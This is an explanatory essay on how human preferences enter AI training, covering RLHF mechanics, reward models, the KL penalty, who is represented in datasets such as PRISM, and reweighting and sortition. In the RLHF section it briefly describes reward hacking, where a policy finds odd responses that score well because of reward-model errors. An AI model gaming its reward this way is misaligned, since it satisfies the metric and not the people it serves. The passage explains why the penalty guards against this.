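# Whose preferences AI systems learn: combining conflicting preferences and accounting for people left out

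## How human preferences enter an AI system

Preference learning means training an AI system on evidence of what people want, such as which of two answers they picked, what they clicked on or what they bought. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, depend on it because nobody can write out everything that makes an answer good, but most people can tell which of two answers is better when they see them side by side. The evidence comes from particular people, but the finished system affects many others, including some who want different things and some who never use it. Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's conflicting preferences into one decision. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent work that applies this theory to training language models.

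### Five routes into a model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. This writing reflects what people approve of, argue for and apologise for, and a model cannot predict it well without picking up those patterns. For this reason, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default. The European Union's AI Act obliges companies to publish a summary of what they trained on. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) each report more than ten trillion tokens of text, a token being a word or part of one. Both companies used Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. People who publish nothing online contribute very little to this stage of training.

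Pairwise comparisons are a more deliberate source. An annotator, a person whom a developer pays or asks to judge a system's outputs, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers through data-work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also mentions preference data from the reinforcement-learning stage in its training summary. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes data that its staff and vendors made, some of it with experienced professionals, but does not mention comparisons. The official form covers where data came from more than how the company used it, so the omission is weak evidence that OpenAI has stopped collecting comparisons.

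Ordinary users also supply evidence of their preferences. Anthropic may train on a chat or coding session if the user presses a thumbs or feedback button or has otherwise agreed to it. It may also use data from its employees' work with internal versions of its models. OpenAI may train on interactions with ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. The two companies probably collect data from somewhat different groups of people, since users who press a feedback button are not a random sample of those who chat. Neither company collects data in these ways from people who don't use its products.

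Purchases matter more in systems that recommend goods, run marketplaces and set prices, which Rawat (2026) covers in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. In one simulation, a retailer's algorithm sets a price each period and learns from a reward equal to its revenue. Sales therefore count as evidence that people want the product, but the reward does not reflect people who wanted it and could not afford it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI names purchase records in its summary, although both list private third-party datasets in terms too general to rule them out.

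Finally, preferences can enter through rules that the developer writes. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a short list of written principles replaces human judgements about harm. The model uses the principles to criticise and revise its own outputs, and the next stage of training uses comparisons made by an AI system. Rawat also describes a variant in which an off-the-shelf language model labels the pairs of outputs, with reported results on a par with those from human labels for summaries and dialogue.

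*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic released a new constitution on 21 January 2026 and uses it directly in training. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to produce training data, including example conversations, responses in line with its values and rankings of possible responses. Researchers at Anthropic have also experimented with training a base model on documents written by other language models, some of them about who Claude is, so a developer's wishes can also enter a model through ordinary-looking text. OpenAI reports that it used earlier models, including GPT-5.6, to generate data for GPT-6 Astra, and lists instruction following and safety among the purposes of its synthetic data. It does not disclose whether those models also ranked responses.

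AI-generated feedback still involves people, but at an earlier point in the process, where they are harder to see. Rawat points out that the preferences now trace back to whatever document or model did the labelling, rather than to a sample of people who could be described. Halpern and colleagues add that a constitution is itself made by combining people's views about principles, and that someone still has to use discretion when two principles conflict.

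How much each route contributes to a given model is not public. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a continuing assessment by the AI Accountability Lab, grades the European summaries from A+ to F. For transparency, Claude Opus 5 received a C and GPT-6 Astra a C+. Both received a D+ for usefulness. The companies' documents are good evidence that a route exists, but poor evidence of how much it contributes or who the people involved are.

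### Reinforcement learning from human feedback, step by step

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, receives a numerical score for it, and adjusts so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a model of what annotators prefer. The best-documented version is still the one OpenAI used to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Its details are four years old, but later methods either keep its structure or are defined by how they differ from it.

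Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly by testing how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups. The contractors first wrote example answers to prompts. Most prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models, and over 96% of the data was in English. Training GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers produced a starting model. This model already has a policy, which is the researchers' term for the probability of giving each possible response to a prompt.

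Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine responses. Each ranking gives a comparison for every pair of responses, so ranking four gives six comparisons and ranking nine gives 36. The contractors had not written most of the prompts and had to guess what the user wanted. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

To get from choices to scores, the method assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a score r, and the chance that an annotator prefers response a to response b depends only on the difference between their scores:

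P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises an option's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Adding ten to every score doesn't change these chances, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Economists call the formula a logit choice model and have long used it to infer what consumers value from their choices.

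The reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log P(preferred response over rejected response). Suppose there are only two responses, and 60 of 100 annotators pick the first. The best fit is a gap between their scores of log(60/40), or about 0.41. The network receives no information about who made each choice, so a hundred people who each pick the first response 60% of the time lead to the same gap as 60 people who always pick it and 40 who never do.

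The reward model is needed because the next step has to score a great many responses that no annotator has seen, so a lot depends on whether its scores carry over. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by splitting their contractors into five groups and training reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. This is decent evidence that the scores transfer from one contractor to another, but much weaker evidence that they transfer to people the company would never have hired.

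In the final step the developer adjusts the policy to earn high scores, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

maximise: average of r(response) − β × KL(new policy, starting policy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. It is the sum, over all responses, of the new probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only for text similar to its training text. Without the penalty, Rawat explains, the policy finds odd responses that score well because of the reward model's mistakes, a failure researchers call reward hacking.

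If training reaches the exact optimum, the new probability of each response is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). A weak penalty, meaning a small β, can therefore turn a modest majority among annotators into a nearly uniform answer for everyone. Take the two responses with the gap of 0.41, and a starting model that gives each of them half the time. With β = 1, the new policy gives the first response 60% of the time, which matches its share among annotators. With β = 0.1, the new policy gives that response 98% of the time, based on the same evidence. (Halpern and colleagues write the penalty with 1/β in place of β, so in their survey a larger β means more drift.)

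Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. This method applies the same formula to the policy itself and learns from the comparisons in one step. Rawat thinks this does not change the question of whose preferences count, which seems right because the method uses the same comparisons and makes the same assumption about them.

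Contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have fit the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, not to human values in general.

### What a comparison leaves out

Utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a person. If Ana prefers taking the train to work over taking the bus, her utility for the train is higher, say 0.8 compared with 0.5 for the bus.

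An ordinal preference records only the order in which someone ranks the options. Suppose Ana ranks the train first, the bus second and walking third. The numbers 3, 2, 1 represent this ranking, and so do 100, 2, 1, because the sizes of the gaps between them have no meaning.

With cardinal utility, the distances between the numbers matter. If Ana's numbers are 0.8 for the train, 0.5 for the bus and 0.4 for walking, then going from bus to train is worth three times as much to her as going from walking to bus. Gambles are the usual way to give this a testable meaning. With these numbers, Ana should be indifferent between taking the bus for certain and a gamble with a one-in-four chance of the train and a three-in-four chance of walking, since 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5.

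Average utility is the sum of everyone's utilities divided by the number of people. If the train is worth 0.8 to Ana and 0.2 to Ben, its average utility is 0.5. Averaging assumes that 0.2 means the same amount of good for Ana as for Ben, a substantial assumption that no record of choices can verify. The average also does not depend on how the good is distributed, so it would still be 0.5 if the train were worth 0.5 to each of them.

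Pairwise comparisons are ordinal. They are collected because, as Rawat notes, an evaluator cannot put a meaningful number on a paragraph but can reliably say which of two is better. The scores in a reward model look cardinal, but the gaps between them come from how often annotators chose one response over another. If the Bradley–Terry assumption held exactly for one typical person, this frequency would be a fair guide to the strength of a preference, because people are more consistent when they care more. It is no longer a fair guide when the data combine people who differ from each other. For example, the gap can be 0.41 when sixty people slightly prefer the first response and forty badly need the second, and also when sixty badly need the first and forty slightly prefer the second.

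### A college-advice assistant

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that builds a chatbot to help high-school students with college admissions and trains it on customers' feedback. Among other things, the company asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a United States aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly but greatly harms low-income students, who rely on such advice to find out how they could afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the missing information about income hidden context, meaning anything that influences a judgement but does not reach the model that learns from it. They also prove that standard reward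 training combines judgements affected by hidden context using a voting rule called the Borda count.

The example below follows theirs but adds a compromise option and a group of non-users. All the numbers are invented. An assistant can respond to a general question about college with campus advice (A), mixed advice (B) or financial-aid information (C). The utilities are cardinal and on the same scale for everyone.

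| Group | People | Customers? | A: campus advice | B: mixed advice | C: financial-aid information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better-off customers | 45 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Low-income customers | 30 | Yes | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Low-income non-users | 25 | No | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The 25 non-users have never opened the assistant, but it affects them because their school counsellors rely on it and pass on its advice. If the company collects feedback from all 75 of its customers and nobody else, those customers are its preference pool, the people whose judgements are in the training data. The affected population is all 100 people, so the 25 non-users are an excluded group.

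Which side is larger depends on whom the company counts. Better-off students are 45 of the 75 customers (60%), but only 45 of the 100 people whose advice depends on the assistant. Should the company count the 25 who aren't customers, and if so, how could anyone learn what they want?

Even the customers disagree with each other. The better-off customers rank the options A, B, C, and the low-income students rank them C, B, A. Switching from A to C leaves each better-off customer 0.3 worse off and each low-income customer 0.8 better off, but more customers lose than gain. Somebody has to decide whether to give the most weight to the number of people on each side, the size of their gains and losses, or how badly off the losers end up.

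No real company has this table. It has a log of choices that doesn't record incomes or how much each choice mattered, and the log has no entries from students the company reaches only through their counsellors. This leaves open what the company and the assistant should each do about the things that nobody involved knows.

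## Choosing whose preferences to collect, and finding who is missing

Most of the college-advice company's customers prefer campus advice (A) to financial-aid information (C), but most of the affected population prefers C. The company therefore has to decide whose preferences to count before it collects any.

### Five possible populations

A developer could try to learn the preferences of its annotators, its customers, all users, the citizens of a country, or everyone the system affects.

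Companies collect preferences from annotators because they can train them, test them and pay them to read unpleasant material. Few people would argue that annotators are the ones whose preferences ought to count. Developers also tend to pick annotators with similar backgrounds because similar people agree more often, according to *Position* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2025). Picking similar annotators is reasonable for arithmetic, where answers are right or wrong, but less so for college advice, where a contractor can only guess what a student needs.

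A company that trains on its customers' feedback is in effect choosing customers as the population whose preferences its system learns. Customers know their own needs and suffer the results of bad answers. But this choice leaves out people who can't pay, and sometimes the people who use the product. A school, for example, may buy an assistant for its students.

Counting all users fixes this last problem. The French government's compar:IA, a public website for comparing chatbots, comes close to doing so. It had gathered 250,000 preference votes by February 2026, and about 89% of its data is in French (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*). The voters chose to visit the site, so they are a sample of interested users rather than of French citizens.

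The democratic case for collecting citizens' preferences is that a widely used assistant affects what a whole country reads and believes, so people should have an equal say in it however often they use it. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) take roughly this view in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* and aim to represent the adult population of the United States. A national sample leaves out people in other countries, even if the company sells the same model there.

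The widest option is to collect preferences from everyone the system affects. *Whose?*, a Stanford textbook chapter on preference learning, separates direct users from affected parties, system designers and society at large. In its example, scientists use an assistant to review papers, and the reviews affect the papers' authors. The chapter warns that looking only at direct users is a common way to miss harm. The main objection to including everyone affected is that the group has no clear boundary. A general chatbot affects almost everyone a little, and it is not obvious that someone it barely affects should count as much as someone who relies on it.

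The right population probably depends on the question. The length of an answer matters mostly to the person reading it, so users are a sensible group to ask about that. Whether to mention financial aid also matters to the 25 students who get the advice second-hand. They gain 0.8 from a switch from A to C, the same as the low-income customers, and it is hard to see why their claim should count for nothing because they don't have an account.

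### People who cannot simply be recruited

Someone has standing if their interests count in the decision. Developers use sampling to get evidence about the people who have standing. A perfect random sample of adults solves the sampling problem for adults, but it doesn't settle whether children, future people or animals should have standing.

These groups differ in how far they can speak for themselves. With a parent's consent, a sixteen-year-old can compare two chatbot answers, but a baby cannot. People who will be born in 2100 cannot answer now, and what they want will depend partly on decisions made today. Animals reveal some preferences by what they approach and avoid, but a hen cannot compare two answers about how to run a farm. If those who cannot compare answers are to count, someone else has to speak for them as a proxy.

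The main argument for using proxies is that having none is usually worse. Without a proxy, the hens' interests count only as much as the annotators happen to care about hens. Courts already appoint guardians for children on similar grounds. Some interests are also clear without a survey, such as a toddler's interest in not being poisoned. Researchers could also check some proxies later by asking eighteen-year-olds whether the adults who spoke for them at twelve got it right.

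There are also serious arguments against using proxies. A proxy may report their own wishes, like a parent who is sure that their child wants to study medicine. Those represented cannot dismiss a bad proxy, and future people and animals cannot even complain. Sincere advocates also disagree, for example about whether to improve hen farms or abolish them. It is also unclear how many votes a proxy should get. Future people may greatly outnumber everyone alive, so counting one vote for each could let their proxies outvote the living, and any smaller number is the designer's own choice.

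These objections apply more to proxies who cast votes than to proxies who give evidence. A child-safety specialist can explain what harms children and how she knows, and the developer can check her reasons and write a rule. The developer still decides what the rule says, so this only reduces the problem. Proxies are also more trustworthy about basic interests than about tastes. The school counsellors in the example could reliably say that many of their students can't afford college. But they would be poor judges of which tone the students like, and may favour short answers because those are easier to pass on.

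Some adults already act as informal proxies for children. When researchers asked 1,500 people how an AI system should behave, some said its answers should be "age-appropriate" if children might see them.

### Who is in existing preference data

The public training summaries for newer models give less detail about annotators than OpenAI gave about InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors, so research datasets are the best place to see who provides the preferences.

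The 1,500 people just mentioned took part in PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected in late 2023 and describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants filled in a survey, talked to some of 21 language models about subjects of their choice, and rated the responses on a sliding scale. For the United Kingdom and the United States, the researchers used samples matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. They ran 33 smaller studies for other countries, with quotas to stop the countries with the most Prolific workers from dominating.

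The 75 countries PRISM is often said to cover are the countries where its participants were born. Over 40% of participants come from the UK and US, and over 65% are white, according to Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample skews White, Western and educated. Only 10% of participants said they were not familiar with language models at all. Every participant was over 18, so a similar study of the college assistant would miss most high-school students.

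Newer projects fill some of these gaps. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) released Community Alignment, a set of 233,319 comparisons from five countries. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected 27,375 ratings in the United States and Germany. PLURAL uses language models to turn each person's answers to national values surveys into invented prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response.

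| Dataset | People | Recruitment | Language | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Kirk and colleagues | 1,500 adults | Prolific | English | Few people from outside the West; no children |
| Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues | About 3,500 annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Samples balanced on age, gender and ethnicity | Several | Every other country, including all of Africa |
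| US–German ratings, Ali and colleagues | 1,095 participants | Prolific | English and German | Prompts about gender only |
| PLURAL, Agarwal and colleagues | 2,000 survey respondents, 100 in each of 20 countries | National surveys | English | None of the respondents compared any responses |
| compar:IA, Termignon and colleagues | Visitors to a public website | Self-selected | Mostly French | People who don't visit the site |

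PLURAL reaches people whom a crowd-work website never would, but it relies on a new kind of proxy, a language model's prediction of what each respondent would have preferred. To check how much of the original information remained, Agarwal and colleagues used a simple classifier to identify which of five countries a respondent came from. It was correct 89.4% of the time using the survey answers and 78.0% of the time using the generated preferences, compared with 20% for guessing. So some information is lost, but most seems to remain.

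They also trained models on the data and compared them with published profiles of national culture. The trained models' error was up to 27.7% lower than that of strong alternatives. However, the profiles come from a study of about 17,300 middle managers, who are not representative of the wider population in countries such as Zimbabwe or Brazil. The researchers also asked people in India, Brazil and Japan which responses were more typical of values in their country, and these evaluators favoured the PLURAL-trained models. This is useful evidence about national stereotypes and averages, but weaker evidence about what individuals want, because the evaluators weren't asked which responses they preferred themselves.

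The choice of raters has a modest effect on how the finished model behaves. Ali and colleagues trained otherwise similar models on equal amounts of feedback from different groups. Men had rated the same responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's feedback did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on feedback from liberals scored 5.0 points higher than models trained on feedback from conservatives, and models trained on feedback from white participants scored 4.7 points higher than models trained on feedback from Black participants. Another language model did the scoring, so a better score partly reflects closer agreement with that model's standard for toxicity or emotional awareness.

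### What PRISM participants asked for

PRISM also asked participants to write a few sentences telling an AI system how to behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted all 1,500 answers by the values they mentioned. Participants asked for truthfulness most often (49%), followed by friendly helpfulness (23%), usefulness (22%) and politeness (22%).

Participants meant different things by truth. Many asked for facts or accuracy. Some wanted the system to rely on reputable sources or expert consensus, while others wanted it to present all sides and let them decide. A few wanted it to say unpopular things and reject "political correctness". An answer that gives the expert consensus with citations satisfies people who trust experts but may look like censorship to people who don't. In one PRISM conversation, a participant asked whether COVID vaccines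 were safe and considered the factually correct replies propaganda.

Other requests directly contradict each other. About 15% of participants mentioned whether the system should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to, 33% wanted it not to, and the rest were mixed. About 11% mentioned restrictions on what it may say, which 65% of them supported and 23% opposed.

The percentages are rough. Two people who sorted the same sample of answers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The answers were also short, around 40 words, so they show what came to mind first. When Kirk and colleagues asked the same participants directly how important factuality and similar qualities were, the average ratings were between 86 and 89 out of 100. The 49% is therefore a better measure of how many people think of truthfulness unprompted than of how many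 want it.

The makeup of the sample probably affects this figure too. In an exploratory analysis, people with graduate degrees were about 11 percentage points more likely to ask for truthfulness, and Latin Americans about 13 points less likely. A more representative sample would correct for that, but developers would still need a follow-up question to learn which kind of truthfulness people had in mind.

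### Reweighting and sortition

If a dataset contains too few people from some group, the simplest fix is to give each of them more weight. The usual weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

Suppose the college-advice company surveys its customers about income and finds that 40% are low-income, compared with 55% of the affected population. It gives each low-income customer a weight of 0.55/0.40 = 1.375 and each better-off customer a weight of 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. The 30 low-income customers, who prefer C, then count as 41.25 people, and the 45 better-off customers, who prefer A, count as 33.75. Support for C rises from 40% to 55%, which is the true figure for all 100 people.

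Organisers of citizens' assemblies use sortition, which means selecting a panel by lottery, along with quotas that make the panel resemble the public. A company could draw a panel of 20 from its 75 customers and require 11 low-income members and 9 better-off ones. Each low-income customer would have an 11 in 30 chance of selection (37%), and each better-off customer a 9 in 45 chance (20%). These chances are in the same ratio as the two weights, so on average the lottery has the same effect as the weights.

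The calculation is harder with many overlapping quotas, because a panel may need enough widowers, people without degrees and young adults all at once. Sana and colleagues use a procedure called LEXIMIN. It considers every lottery over panels that meet the quotas and picks the one that gives the person least likely to be selected the highest possible chance. It then does the same for the next least likely person, and so on. This prevents the lottery from nearly ruling anyone out when a more even alternative exists.

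They applied it to 1,394 PRISM participants, with quotas matching US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 people. They then trained copies of Llama 3.1, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, in two ways. One copy learned only from the panel. Another learned from everyone, but with each person i weighted by π(i), their chance of selection:

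training loss = sum of π(i) × L(i), divided by the sum of π(i)

Here L(i) is the model's average error on that person's comparisons. Averaging for each person first keeps someone who made 200 comparisons from counting more than someone who made 20. According to the Stanford chapter, annotators who make many comparisons otherwise dominate the data.

For the test, the researchers used a list of 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had written and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, 3,000 in all, and then ranked the models' answers to each question five times.

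| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Share of match-ups won |
|---|---|---|---|
| One panel drawn by lottery | 145 | 5,737 | 61.5% |
| PRISM's US census sample | 230 | 9,541 | 53.0% |
| Everyone, weighted by chance of selection | 1,394 | 57,750 | 50.1% |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 48.2% |
| No preference training | None | None | 37.2% |

The order was the same for two smaller models. Sana and colleagues conclude that representative data brings a model closer to what a representative public asked for. The results support this somewhat, but less than the top row suggests.

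The panel and the weighted data are based on the same quotas, and Sana and colleagues prove that, averaged over all possible panels, the two kinds of training have the same objective. Representativeness therefore can't easily explain why the panel model did so much better than the weighted one. The gap might be luck, since they drew only one panel and their error margins don't cover variation between panels. It might also arise because the panel model went through a small dataset about twenty times, while the weighted model went through the full one twice. They partly tested this by training the panel model for fewer steps, and the ranking of the models did not change.

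Comparing the weighted and unweighted data is more informative, because both contain the same people and comparisons. The weighted model won 52.0% of its direct match-ups against the unweighted one, with a 95% confidence interval of 50.6% to 53.4%. The effect is probably real but small, and part of it may come from evening out the influence of heavy and light contributors.

The panel itself is also a problem, because only 56 of its 145 members took part from the United States, and 27 were in the UK. A British widow who matched the quotas was therefore used to represent an American one.

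### What weighting cannot repair

Reweighting gave the college-advice company the right answer only because low-income non-users in the example want the same things as low-income customers. The company cannot learn this from its customers.

Without that assumption, it knows that 30 of the 75 customers prefer C, and nothing about the other 25 people. If u is the share of non-users who prefer C, then:

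support for C among all 100 people = 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × u = 0.30 + 0.25u

Support for C is 30% if none of the non-users prefer it and 55% if all of them do. The true figure is 55%, but the company can't tell which option has a majority because the range includes 50%.

The range is 25 points wide because a quarter of the population is missing, and it would be just as wide with 75 million customers out of 100 million people. The company also has to know that the missing quarter exists, because if it had never heard of the counsellors, it would report 40% with great confidence.

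Weighting can't close the gap because it multiplies the answers collected, and a group missing from the sample has no answers to multiply. The formula for the group's weight also divides by zero, because its share of the sample is zero. Sortition has the same limit, because the company can't fill a quota of 25 non-users from a list of customers.

In practice, developers use a similar group in place of the missing one. Weighting by income assumes that customers and non-customers with the same income are equally likely to prefer each option. This could easily be false. Perhaps the non-users' counsellors already explain financial aid well, and these students lack campus advice instead. Then all 25 might prefer A, and true support for C would be 30%. The weighted estimate would still be 55%, and the customer data would not reveal the error.

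Stand-ins may be unreliable in general, partly because people in the same demographic group often disagree. Within each group that Ali and colleagues used for training, agreement about toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People also go missing for reasons connected to their preferences. The Stanford chapter describes a feedback loop in which users stop using a system that serves them badly, and the system then serves them even worse because it has less data from them. If the low-income students who most wanted C have already given up on the assistant, the ones who remain are a misleading guide to the rest.

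The better remedy is to talk to a few of the missing people, because the company would learn more about whether C has a majority from ten non-users than from any number of extra customers. Option C has a majority if at least 21 of the 25 non-users prefer it. Suppose the company interviews ten of them at random and all ten prefer C. If only 20 or fewer of the 25 preferred C, this would happen at most about 6% of the time.

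Even a sample that includes everyone can misrepresent their preferences if people never see the option they want. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their choices with the output of 21 language models. People differed widely in whether they preferred traditional or secular answers, and in whether they preferred answers that stress security or self-expression. The models' English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model generated four candidate answers to a prompt, often none was traditional. A religious annotator then has to choose among four secular answers, and the data record a preference for one of them.

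The same thing would happen in the college example if the assistant never produced C. Low-income customers would choose the mixed advice (B) over A, and the company would conclude that they wanted B. Zhang and colleagues found that asking one model for four responses representing diverse values raised the share of prompts with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%.

### Whether broad representation is affordable

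Sahoo and colleagues argue that no RLHF method can represent diverse human values, withstand manipulation and changed conditions, and remain computationally feasible all at once, which they call a "trilemma". They estimate that current systems use 1,000 to 10,000 samples from similar annotators, while true global representation would need 10 million to 100 million. They add that the number of operations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a situation.

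The resources needed grow exponentially when a system must be both representative and robust, so this result does not by itself justify a company giving up on broad representation. With 50 yes-or-no features there are about 10^15 possible situations, and a guarantee that covers all of them will be resource-intensive whoever the annotators are. The paper states the trilemma informally and sketches the reasoning without a full proof. It concedes that worst-case reasoning may overstate the resources needed in particular settings, and suggests testing against around a hundred realistic scenarios instead. It also says that current systems have a lot of room to improve before they reach any theoretical limit.

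Representation alone is much cheaper. Sahoo and colleagues define it as estimating a population's average valuation of a system to within a small error, such as 0.01. For a yes-or-no preference, the number of randomly chosen people needed to get within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, is:

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01² ≈ 9,600

The number of people a survey needs for a given margin of error is practically the same for a large city and for the whole world. About 1,070 people are enough for a margin of three percentage points, which is acceptable for many purposes. The national surveys behind PLURAL typically have at least 1,200 respondents per country, and together they include 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories.

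A figure of 10 million is plausible if a developer wants one-point accuracy on a thousand separate questions and asks new people each time. But one person can answer many questions, and a reward model applies some of what it learns from one prompt to others. The estimate of current practice also looks too low. The rankings behind InstructGPT amount to at least 198,000 comparisons, and Community Alignment and compar:IA each have more than 230,000.

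Paying participants is not the main expense either. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or £10.50 a person. Paying 9,600 people at this rate would cost about £100,000, before platform fees and staff. The harder problem is finding people who are not on platforms such as Prolific. Agarwal and colleagues wanted to test their models with evaluators in Malaysia and Zimbabwe, but Prolific did not have enough participants in either country. The national surveys reached people in both countries through trained interviewers who met them face to face.

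## Choosing what counts as evidence of a preference

Even if the college-advice company recruits the right people, including some of the non-users, it still has to decide what to ask them or what to watch them do. It could pay them to compare answers, ask them what they want, record what they read, or give them information and time to think before asking for their views. The same student may appear to want campus advice (A) by one method and financial-aid information (C) by another.

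### Four kinds of evidence

When annotators are paid to compare responses, their choices mostly measure how well each response meets a standard that somebody else wrote. An annotator may judge that one response follows the instructions better than another without wanting to read either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgement, meaning a judgement of how good something is as an answer rather than how much the annotator wants it. The method fails when annotators understand the standard differently. For example, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*).

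A stated preference is what someone says they want, in a survey or in an instruction to an assistant. People can state preferences about situations that have never come up and options nobody has offered. But they leave out what seems too obvious to mention. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) describe a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and may end up with a non-refundable ticket and an extremely long layover. People also adjust their answers to sound more respectable.

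Researchers infer a revealed preference from a choice in ordinary life, such as which page a student opens or where she applies. The choice shows what she did given the options, information and money she had at the time. She doesn't have to describe her preference, and she has less reason to pretend because she lives with the result. But researchers have to guess why she made the choice to infer what she wants. A student who never opens the financial-aid page may not need aid, or may not know that she qualifies.

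A judgement reached after reflection is what someone thinks once she has the relevant facts and has had time to consider them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) discusses an idealised version: the preferences a person would have if she were rational and informed. Nobody can observe these directly, so a developer has to estimate them by correcting observed preferences or get real people to reflect, which takes much longer and gives influence to whoever briefs them. Gabriel also notes that a rational and well-informed person can still want to harm herself or someone else.

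### How well choices predict choices

Revealed preferences have practical advantages. Data on them are plentiful, economists have long studied them, and an AI system can respond to behaviour in real time without waiting for instructions. There is now some experimental evidence that people communicate better with AI agents through choices than through words.

Ellis and Huang recruited American adults through Prolific between February and April 2026 and analysed the results for 267 of them. Each subject first made 13 choices between two lotteries. Each lottery was a set of money prizes with known probabilities. She then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on her behalf, and she could look at her earlier choices as she wrote. Finally, she made 13 more choices between new but similar lotteries, without knowing that the researchers would use these to grade the agents. Her bonus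 came from one randomly drawn lottery that either she or an agent had picked, so she had a reason to take every stage seriously.

For each subject, one agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 received her first 13 choices and another received her written instructions. The agent with the choices correctly predicted 74% of her later choices on average, and the agent with the instructions 71%. The difference is statistically significant but comes to less than half a question out of 13. GPT-5.4 produced similar results. An agent that knew nothing about the subject scored 65%, so the choices added nine points and the instructions six.

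Two choices on suitable questions were enough to match the subjects' written instructions. Those instructions seem to have fallen short because people find their preferences hard to write down. When Claude wrote the instructions from a subject's 13 choices, the agent that followed them scored 73%. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as the subjects' own.

The advantage of choices was greatest for people who depart from the standard theory of rational gambling. Such a person might take a certain prize over an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The theory rules this out because the second choice only divides both probabilities by four. People probably find such a preference hard to explain.

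Subjects' choices worked better as evidence for 46% of subjects and written instructions for 28%, with ties for the rest. Subjects were also poor at judging which worked better for them, since 56% delegated to the better agent when ties are excluded, which is not clearly above chance. When agents received both kinds of evidence and the two conflicted, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%.

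None of this shows that an assistant ought to serve people's choices. Ellis and Huang graded both agents against further choices of the same kind, so the instructions counted as wrong whenever a subject departed from them. If a subject writes "always take the safer option" and later goes for a big prize, an agent that gambles for her scores better than one that does what she asked. Which agent served her better depends on whether she had changed her mind or had a lapse, which the match rate doesn't measure. By the same measure, an agent that kept buying cigarettes for a smoker who had asked for help quitting would score very well. Ellis and Huang accept that a person's true preferences may be unclear when her words and actions diverge.

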